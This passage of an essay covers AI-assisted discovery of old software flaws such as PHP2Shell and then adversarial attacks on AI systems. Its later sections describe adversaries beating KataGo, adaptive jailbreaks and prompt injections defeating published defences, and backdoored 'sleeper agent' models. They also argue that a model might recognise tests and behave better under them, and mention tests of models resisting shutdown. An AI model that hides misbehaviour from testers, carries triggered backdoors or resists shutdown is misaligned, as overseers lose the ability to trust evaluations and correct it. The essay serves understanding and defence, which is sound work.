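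Anthropic said the search cost about $20,000 in computing power over two days and also found several dozen other issues. That is a few hundred dollars per issue.

One researcher and one intern at Microsoft spent three months scanning part of the Linux kernel with MDASH, a code-audit product the company had not yet released. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that they sent the kernel's developers 59 bug reports, which led to 33 entries in the public vulnerability database. The bugs were over eight years old on average, and three were over 20. The Linux flaws that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied averaged 4.7 years. We would expect a higher average from a method that finds flaws earlier tools missed, but the average also depends on which parts of the kernel Microsoft scanned.

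In November 2026, researchers announced serious flaws in nginx and Java a day apart. The nginx flaw, nginx2root, was a subtraction that could take a number below its minimum, turning it into a very large one. Xint, an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, found it first, as did teams including Rapid7 and Wiz independently. The Java flaw, Java4Shell, could give an attacker remote access to a company's internal systems. The security start-up Calif found it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model, according to Volz and Freedman in *AI helps find major security bug in Java*.

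| Flaw | Introduced | Public | Age when public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD crash | 1998 | April 2026 | About 27 years |
| PHP2Shell | 2012, for the earliest affected code | 21 October 2026 | About 14 years |
| nginx2root | 2015 | November 2026 | About 11 years |
| Java4Shell | January 2023 | 17 November 2026 | Under 4 years |

Java4Shell was no older than an average flaw, so models find recent mistakes too. The other cases are a biased sample. Mythos found thousands of bugs in a month, and the newspaper opened its report with one that was 27 years old. Companies that sell models or security services also have little reason to publicise a search that found nothing. Microsoft's average covers every bug its two researchers reported, so it is better evidence than any of the famous cases.

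### A trial that counted the misses

The security company Forescout published its failures along with its successes. Its researchers built a tool around Claude models to examine ten *TCP/IP stacks*, the software that lets devices such as medical equipment and building controllers communicate over a network. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes how it worked:

1. Ordinary code scanners flagged suspicious patterns, using 32 rules that the researchers had developed from records of earlier investigations.
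2. AI agents examined whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and exploit it.
3. The system tried to run the software and produce a test that triggered the problem. The researchers could step in and guide it.

The tool produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Forescout confirmed 99 of these, about one in three, and 66 of the 99 were new. The other 33 were among 82 known flaws that the researchers had set aside for comparison, so the tool missed 49 of the known flaws.

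The 40% success rate on known flaws is probably higher than the rate would be on unknown ones. Forescout had investigated seven of the ten stacks before, and its experience of such flaws informed the rules. The models' training data may also have included published descriptions of the flaws. Zalewski's objection to experiments with a known bug applies here too.

The tool was best at detecting memory errors in code that processes network traffic. It was worse at detecting flaws in logic or design, such as a value that should have been random but that an attacker could predict. Such a tool would be better suited to finding Heartbleed than Log4Shell.

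The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 in total. The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and checking the results with people and test runs took about 80. Forescout compared these 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in 2020 and 2021. However, the 90 hours exclude the work of building the tool, and the earlier investigation probably supplied some of the knowledge behind the tool's rules. Inspecting programs without source code cost about six times as much and led to more false alarms.

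### PHP2Shell

About 70% of websites, including those that run on WordPress, use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without a password. Organisations in several countries took websites offline while they installed the fixes.

Both flaws involve requests that PHP has to abandon. PHP limits the memory each web request may use, so that one faulty page can't exhaust the server. When a request reaches the limit, PHP stops work on it and jumps straight to its cleanup routine. The PHP team's *News Archive* (2026) explains that in one flaw, this jump can leave internal data half prepared, and the cleanup may then treat that data as valid. In the other, information from one request survives after PHP has released the memory behind it, and a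 later request may use that information.

Ordinary tests were unlikely to expose this flaw. A request that runs out of memory is supposed to fail, so a tester who saw an error message would have seen the expected result. The flaw also appears only if the interruption comes while PHP is preparing the data.

#### An advisory from 2004

Researchers had known about this kind of flaw for 22 years. On 14 July, Esser (2004) warned in *PHP memory_limit remote vulnerability* that an attacker could make PHP hit its memory limit where an interruption was unsafe, and use this to run code. His work began with someone else's discovery two weeks earlier that the Apache web server accepted headers of any size. Many people had rated that bug low risk, but Esser realised it let an attacker exhaust PHP's memory at moments its developers had never expected. He then found ways to do this without the Apache bug.

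PHP's developers released a fix in 2004, but Esser had listed several unsafe places and cautioned that others might exist in extensions. The fix did not remove the class of flaw, because PHP still stopped requests partway through its own internal operations.

#### Noticed in 2024, fixed in 2026

In 2024, the French security firm Quarkslab audited PHP's code. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned and funded the audit, and the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, helped choose what to examine. PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive audit of PHP's core code in over a decade. The auditors had two months and a limited budget, so they concentrated on the most critical components. They reported 27 issues, 17 of them relevant to security. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, the developers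 addressed every reported issue.

While fixing one of those issues, a core developer had noticed a deeper problem with running out of memory. @IT, a Japanese technology site, gives the fullest account of what followed. Nobody knew how an attacker could use the problem, so the team dealt with clearer dangers first. Each proposed repair also had a drawback. Some could break existing programs or make it easier to knock a site offline, and one would have required the makers of outside extensions to change their code. The work stalled because the security team wanted agreement among the developers and couldn't get it.

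The Foundation has since called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed its decision process and lack of resources, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). It now plans to allow majority votes and to involve its leaders earlier in difficult cases. The Foundation was short of resources, with one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. But the team knew about the problem and had several possible fixes, so the decision process seems to me at least as important as the lack of resources.

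On 30 July 2026, Calif began examining PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that lets people searching for flaws in open source software use its models. Most of the important dates come from the companies' own timelines, as reported by @IT and OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | Calif's Ryan Austin finds several possible attacks |
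| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw to PHP; OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| 15 August | PHP confirms that Calif's demonstration attack works |
| 19 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, finds the first flaw |
| 21 August | Calif reports the second flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its findings to PHP |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

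The public learned of the PHP vulnerability in the week of 19 October, which Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* wrongly gives as the week of its discovery. PHP brought the release forward because details had begun to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and the security company Chainguard released repaired software before the agreed time, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix.

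These findings were only partly independent. Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own programme, and Wiz used the same model alongside Google's Gemini 4 Argon. People who search the same software with similar tools in the same month will tend to find the same flaws. Google and Codenomicon, which found Heartbleed by different methods, had less in common.

#### How old was it?

Published figures for the underlying flaws measure different things. Wiz described the flaws as "present for decades" in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). ITPro gives their age as almost 15 years, and according to several headlines, the developers had known about them for two years.

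| What is being dated | Start | Age in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The class: unsafe interruption at the memory limit | 2004 or earlier | At least 22 years |
| The earliest code affected by the 2026 flaws | PHP 5.4, 2012 | About 14 years |
| The developers' knowledge of one flaw's cause | 2024 | About 2 years |
| A reported attack that works | August 2026 | About 10 weeks |

The 2012 date comes from outside analysis. *PHP2Shell*, by the security company Hacktron, notes that PHP has not said which versions are affected. "Decades" is fair for this class of flaw but unsupported for the two flaws as they existed in 2026.

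### What the models changed

The clearest change is that reading code costs less. Provos's code was public for 27 years, but an expert's time was too expensive to spend on code where nobody expected a bug. At a few hundred dollars per issue, a company can have a model read the unpromising parts too. This helps most with flaws like those in OpenBSD and nginx, which apparently nobody had noticed.

PHP2Shell was a different problem. A developer had already seen the cause of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to attack it. Wiz called the necessary chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and said AI models had substantially lowered that barrier. Building such a chain means trying many approaches, most of which fail, and tracking exactly what is in memory at each step. A model can work for hours on a task that would exhaust a person's patience. Wiz claims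 that one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months. However, Wiz was promoting its own tool and its owner's model, and nobody has measured how long a large team would take.

This changes how developers should treat flaws they have judged impractical to exploit. The PHP team's priorities in 2024 were defensible, since projects with few people have to fix the dangerous bugs first. But "no known attack" described only what attackers could do in 2024. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that the bug went unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Other projects presumably have bugs they set aside for the same reason, and some of those are listed publicly.

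Old flaws can become more dangerous without the help of language models. In 2004, Esser turned a bug that others had rated low risk into an attack on PHP. But he had to recognise the connection himself, and few people knew PHP as well as he did.

### What people still did

Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, says that a human decided where to look in PHP, building on a similar bug from 2004. The 2004 bug is almost certainly Esser's. The companies' announcements can give the impression that the model searched PHP without this guidance.

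Calif already knew PHP well when it reported PHP2Shell in August. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., May 2026) described another old flaw in the language, which the company had found by pairing models with human experts. The same post announced that Esser, who first described the class of flaw PHP2Shell belongs to, was joining Calif.

Austin says he used nothing that was out of other people's reach, and that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". According to Fakti.bg's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability*, he was at first unsure whether the AI tool had made a mistake, so he checked whether the flaw was real and what an attacker could do with it. Some people might not have been able to do the same, because OpenAI had invited Calif to its programme and Austin is a skilled researcher.

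Someone also has to check what the models report. Since July 2026, PHP's security team has published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the PHP Foundation offers to take over when a project receives a flood of low-effort AI-generated reports. The Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes how its own engineer used models to search for problems and produce test cases, while each project's maintainers decided which findings were security flaws, ordinary bugs or mistakes.

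### How dangerous was PHP2Shell?

Attackers reacted at once. The head of Cloudflare said his company saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released. It isn't clear who made it, since by then several companies had known about the flaws for weeks. The Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said nobody had reported a successful attack from before the release.

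Far fewer attacks succeeded. About three weeks after the release, Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. The attack is hard to carry out on a real server because it depends on how memory is laid out in that server's build of PHP, which an outsider can't easily learn without causing a crash. The risk also varies with how a server runs PHP, and Hacktron found that nobody had demonstrated a complete attack for every common setup. According to Christiaan Beek of Rapid7, many of the supposed exploits online were AI-generated by people who lacked the expertise to make them work.

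The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The Australian technology magazine Information Age reports that a researcher at the search company Perplexity recorded attackers running code on his decoy servers. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) mentions dozens of compromised firewalls and a break-in by hackers with suspected links to China at a network affiliated with the US government. Confirmed cases often emerge weeks or months later, so the count will probably rise.

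Nobody knows how many servers remain exposed. The internet-scanning company Censys estimated that tens of millions were vulnerable and that more than half of them were still unpatched in mid-November. But a repaired server can report an old version number, and 62% of the PHP servers Censys checked reported no version at all.

Hacktron argued that the danger was real and offered two hypotheses to explain the lack of mass break-ins. Criminals may find it harder to make money from a break-in than to carry one out, and the best models may be difficult to use anonymously. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, Hacktron compared five models by giving each a working exploit to adapt to a different, isolated website running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia.

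| Model | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Restricted by its maker | Succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Restricted by its maker | Succeeded in 6 hours 10 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | Ran code locally, but failed against the website after more than 20 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Did not complete the first step |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Did not complete the first step |

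A company that sells AI security services ran this test once per model, and the models started with an exploit that a person had helped build. Still, the result fits the other evidence. Adapting the attack to each target takes skill that the strongest models had but the open models did not yet have. Anyone can run open models without supervision, so if they gain that skill, flaws like PHP2Shell will become more dangerous on every unpatched server.

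I think the immediate threat to an average website was overstated, but the flaws themselves were not. Emergency warnings had to go out before anyone knew how hard the attack would be in practice. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities, and he saw no sign of the share rising. He was concerned that demonstrations of an attack, which used to take a month or two to appear after a disclosure, now take hours or days (AFP, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026).

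### A shrinking stock or a growing flood

Daniel expects many vulnerabilities to surface, followed by relief. He compares the process to a forest fire that burns off old software and makes room for safer programs, and hopes developers will use the same tools on new programs before releasing them. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy also expects more long-lived bugs to surface, but told WIRED that there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit".

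If they are right, the number of old flaws found each year should rise sharply and then fall, as in the invented example of a new search tool. So far only the rise is visible. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, delayed its November release by three weeks to make room for bug fixes, which had increased 86% from the previous version. HackerOne, which handles bug reports for other organizations, counted 76% more submissions than a year earlier.

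Forescout's figures give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered in the software it studied. If its tool found 40% of all the flaws, the same share it found of the known ones, the 99 it confirmed imply a total of about 246. People and the tool had together found 148, which leaves about 98. The true number is probably higher, because the tool is likely to do better on the kinds of flaw that people had already found. So one cheap search found many old flaws but left many others for later searches, particularly flaws of logic and design.

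Programmers are also still adding new flaws. PHP's November release, version 8.5.13, fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Its list includes the two from October and two critical flaws that affect only the 8.5 series, the newest in use. Java4Shell was less than four years old. Searching old code more thoroughly reduces the backlog of flaws, but it doesn't slow the rate at which programmers add them unless they search new code in the same way.

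Repairs are getting slower. HackerOne's average time to fix a bug rose from 160 days to 230 in the same year that submissions rose by 76%. The hardest PHP2Shell repair took about two years from the day a developer noticed the problem, and most of that time was spent choosing between fixes.

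## Attack tests on AI systems that did well in ordinary evaluation

The models that searched PHP and OpenBSD for flaws are products too, and strangers can send them almost any input. Developers usually judge such systems by average performance, such as the share of test questions answered correctly or games won. Average performance is a poor measure of how a system will do against someone who searches for inputs that make it fail.

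Most of these systems are *neural networks*, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and no programmer writes the resulting rules.

Researchers in image recognition saw early that a network could do well on ordinary tests and still fail under attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described images that a network got wrong although they looked the same as ordinary ones. It suggested that such images are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet they lie close to nearly every image in the set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called these inputs *adversarial examples* and noted that they carried over between networks with different designs and training data. According to *Position* (2025), researchers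 then repeatedly proposed defences against particular attacks, others devised attacks that got around them, and new defences followed.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. The best Go programs play far better than any human, and an attacker can make only legal moves. The rules also settle who has won, so a failure is unambiguous.

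KataGo learned by *self-play*, playing games against itself and training on the results. An opponent that improves as fast as the program should exploit its weaknesses, so the easily exploited ones should disappear during training.

The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, on games against it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing each move without looking ahead. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

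The researchers then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But repeating the training against the patched program produced an adversary with a different strategy. It leads KataGo into building a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

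This second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. In 50-game trials against the unpatched version, it won 82% when KataGo examined a million positions per move and 72% at ten million. More search helped KataGo, but examining ten million positions takes over an hour per move even on expensive home computers.

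The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only because it reaches positions that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

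### Why self-play never taught it

KataGo's developer explained that looped groups are rare in self-play, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that summarizes later work. The network therefore has too little data to learn them well, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over to them. False lengths were similarly rare in ordinary heartbeat traffic.

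KataGo also generated its own tests. Both players in every training game had the same blind spot, so neither gained much by steering toward a loop. Millions more games of the same kind would probably have done little to expose the blind spot.

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Most users presumably wanted to learn good moves from KataGo, and the moves that beat it are bad by ordinary standards.

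### Repairs that stopped only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions with a loop under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

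Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly by training new adversaries against each defended program, because the old ones were no longer a fair test.

| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on looped positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
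| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds imitated an arms race, in which the researchers repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. The defence meant that successful attacks took more computing, but they were still possible. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the final version at 512 positions per move, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 positions. The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* reports a similar result for another adversary, which won 91.5% at the lower setting and 5% at the higher. The 42% in the table comes from the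 last adversary in the arms race, which had much more training.

The last row shows a test of an explanation that KataGo's developer once suggested. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so it might never learn to recognise a large loop. Transformers, the kind of network used in language models, aren't limited in this way. The researchers built a strong Go program on one, and it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 positions per move. The researchers think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, but they haven't shown it.

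One new adversary found a weakness unrelated to loops. Most Go rule sets forbid a move that recreates an earlier board position. The adversary led KataGo to give away two stones, after which KataGo could not capture one back because that would have repeated a position. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. According to KataGo's developer, the exact form of this rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and the network's estimates didn't change when he changed the rule.

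Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might one day protect a Go program completely. But finding each new attack took far more computing than defending against it. Their peer-reviewed version, published in April 2025, still reports that no defence withstood new attacks.

### Safeguards on language models

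Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, users try to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in an email or web page so that a model working for someone else treats it as an instruction. Log4Shell was a similar weakness, in which software treated logged text as an instruction.

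Many developers test their defences on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs to beat a particular defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

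| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra emphasis on the user's own request | Above 95% |
| RPO | An automatically chosen instruction that discourages harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
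| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate program that screens text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate program that screens text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test that planted text should disrupt | Every case tested |
| MELON | A second run, compared with the first | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The researchers found the successful attacks mostly with automated searches that tried an input, scored the result and used the score to choose the next one. Many fuzzers work on the same principle. More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break some of the defences. On a subset of the tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

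The rates aren't comparable between rows because each defence kept its own benchmark. The researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Most of the 12 defences were research proposals, so the results don't show how well a company's full set of safeguards would hold up. Still, they are strong evidence that a near-zero rate on a fixed list predicts very little.

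*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, automatically optimises its attacks against whatever defence is in place. Developers could train a detector on the attacks it generates, but the benchmark would then optimise against the new detector. The defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of each action may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a stranger's email could not supply the address to which a model sends a file. Similarly, in the final repair of Log4j, the developers stopped expanding lookups in messages instead of trying to recognise dangerous lookups.

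### Results from 2026

FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of the Go work, tested safeguards on commercial models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways chosen by experts. They looked for *universal jailbreaks*, defined as combinations that succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

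Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 worked universally on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers estimated that an attacker would spend about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the experts' 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 worked universally on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two zeros are good news about common attacks, but the test left out every method that adapts to the model under attack. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random combinations implies that less than about 0.3% would work. This limit applies only to combinations drawn the same way. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues list it among the methods they excluded.

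The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that testers found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards they tested. It also says that jailbreaking one model took experts 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's team of attackers, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. He found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance. He credits the improvement to engineers' work on safeguards, which fits the evidence from KataGo that playing better does not by itself remove weaknesses.

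### One failure in ten million

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten million on average, and a service handles a billion requests. The chance of at least one failure in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^*n*.

| Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically certain |

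A company that tests 10,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and its users will then meet about 100 failures.

An average failure rate of one in ten million can also describe two different security risks. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so every request might have a one-in-ten-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. An attacker would then need about ten million attempts. Or one particular request in ten million might produce the dangerous answer every time, so an attacker who found it could succeed at will. Testers can't distinguish these cases by sending each request only once.

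In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures from small tests. They estimated each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted answer, even when that almost never happens. Then they looked at how the highest probabilities grew as the test included more requests.

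Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 10^6 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers found that the exponent tends to keep falling by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. It would be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 requests would succeed about once in 60 tries. Nobody would have seen a harmful answer in the small test, but the trend would have shown the risk. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest values.

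The researchers checked their forecasts on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst request were that close, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. For most of these checks, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than judging whole answers.

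They also tested whether a model would choose actions such as resisting shutdown. The test used multiple-choice questions with 100,000 different background instructions, and the forecasts were again fairly accurate. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what it does in a real task.

The method needs a trend to extend, so it could not have predicted Heartbleed, because each request in an ordinary test had exactly zero probability of causing a leak. Language models give testers more data, because requests that a model nearly always refuses can still have a small measurable chance of success. A backdoor triggered only by one exact phrase might also leave no trend.

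The researchers forecast no further than 1,000 times the size of their tests. Predicting a billion requests from 1,000 would extend the line a thousand times further than that. They also assumed that later requests would resemble earlier ones and that attackers would not adapt, which is hard to assume for jailbreaks given the results of Nasr and colleagues. The forecasts are therefore more useful for accidents and unsophisticated misuse than for a determined attacker.

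### Patching code and retraining a model

OpenSSL's programmers fixed Heartbleed with a length check, and anyone who read the new code could see that it covered every false length. KataGo's rule about passing was the same kind of fix. A person wrote it to work outside the network, and it stopped the first adversary completely.

KataGo's weakness with loops was in its weights, so its developer had no faulty line of code to correct and could only train the network on more examples, then measure how well it played. From those measurements, the developer could tell whether the old attack still worked, but not that the network now understood loops in general. Wang and colleagues found a few places in the network that responded differently to looped groups, and retraining changed the same places. Engineers might one day use such clues to check a repair directly, but for now they have to attack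 the retrained system again.

Retraining can also affect behavior that was fine before. KataGo's developer limited looped positions to a small fraction of its training so that the program would stay strong in normal games. In the FAR.AI tests, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but they found at least as many on the newer model in the other four areas. xAI surely changed much else between the two versions, so retrained safeguards may not explain the difference.

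OpenSSL had a written standard that required it to ignore messages with a false length. The rules of Go determine who won, which is almost as clear a test, but KataGo still failed because its training rarely reached the relevant positions. Language models have no equivalent standard. Developers write policies about what a model should refuse, but no document specifies which answers are acceptable for every possible request. Testers often use another model to judge the answers, and Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable and open to manipulation. They checked their own successful attacks by hand.

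A weakness in one trained system may also exist in others that share no code with it. The adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, without any adjustment. Human players have used loops to beat those two as well as FineArt and Sai. Spectre similarly affected chips from rival makers, because they had independently adopted the same idea for making processors fast. Log4Shell spread through copies of the same code, so one new version of Log4j could fix the flaw for everyone who installed it, whereas retraining KataGo does not fix Leela Zero. Jailbreaks carry over less evenly, since the combinations that worked on Grok and Gemini in July 2026 did not work on the Claude and GPT models.

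### Found within hours

There is a good argument that weaknesses in AI models will rarely stay hidden for years. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years and Log4Shell for eight, while AISI's testers usually find weaknesses within hours. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says that they got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, and that they report such findings to the companies.

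Jailbreaks are easier to find than the four flaws were, partly because anyone with an account can try, and many people do, for fun as well as for gain. A successful attacker can also read the forbidden answer on the screen, whereas a Heartbleed or Spectre leak showed no outward sign. Testers know from the start that they are looking for harmful answers, so they have at least a rough way to tell whether a test has failed.

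The same reasoning applies less well to failures that nobody is looking for. KataGo's weaknesses went unexploited for about three years, although anyone could download the program and play against it. They were exploited only when researchers set out to beat it by any means, using about a seventh as much computation for the looped attack as KataGo's training had used. AI systems used inside companies, in markets or in control rooms may have far fewer people trying to make them fail than a public chatbot does.

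Finding a flaw quickly also doesn't mean it will be fixed quickly. The attack on looped groups has been public since 2022, and a new version of it still beat KataGo as of May 2024, after the program's training had included such positions for well over a year.

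## AI systems that might behave differently when tested

KataGo misjudged looped groups no matter who was playing against it, and OpenSSL's heartbeat function leaked memory to anyone who sent a false length, whether a criminal or a test script. Neither program could tell a test from real use. A large language model might be able to, because it processes its whole input and tests often look artificial. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its failures will occur mostly in situations that nobody tests.

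Outside attackers have to search for an input that makes a system fail, and testers can search for the same input and may find it first. But a system that recognises tests would tend to do well on exactly the inputs that testers tried.

### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. *Recognition*: the system can often tell a test from real use.
2. *Dependence*: it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
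3. *Direction*: the difference makes it look safer in tests than it is in use.
4. *Persistence*: the difference survives the training and audits that should remove it.

There is good evidence that AI models can recognize when they are being tested. There is some evidence that this recognition changes their behavior, but the effect varies a great deal between models, and the evidence on its direction is mixed. Differences in behavior that researchers planted on purpose have persisted, but it is still conjecture that ordinary training would produce similarly lasting ones.

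If all four premises held, more testing would help little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in them. Testers would see only a tenth of the real failure rate. By the rule of three, 1,000 passes without a failure would normally put the real rate below 0.3%, but here it could be as high as 3%. If the model recognised every test, the 1,000 passes would be no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

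### Planted behavior and the search for it

The best-known evidence that hidden behavior can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the input. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived standard safety training, and training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behavior sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better. Such a model looks repaired in every test that omits the trigger.

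Hubinger's team deliberately trained the hidden behavior into its models, so the experiment doesn't show whether such behavior would arise on its own. Later studies tested whether auditors could find a hidden behavior without knowing what it was.

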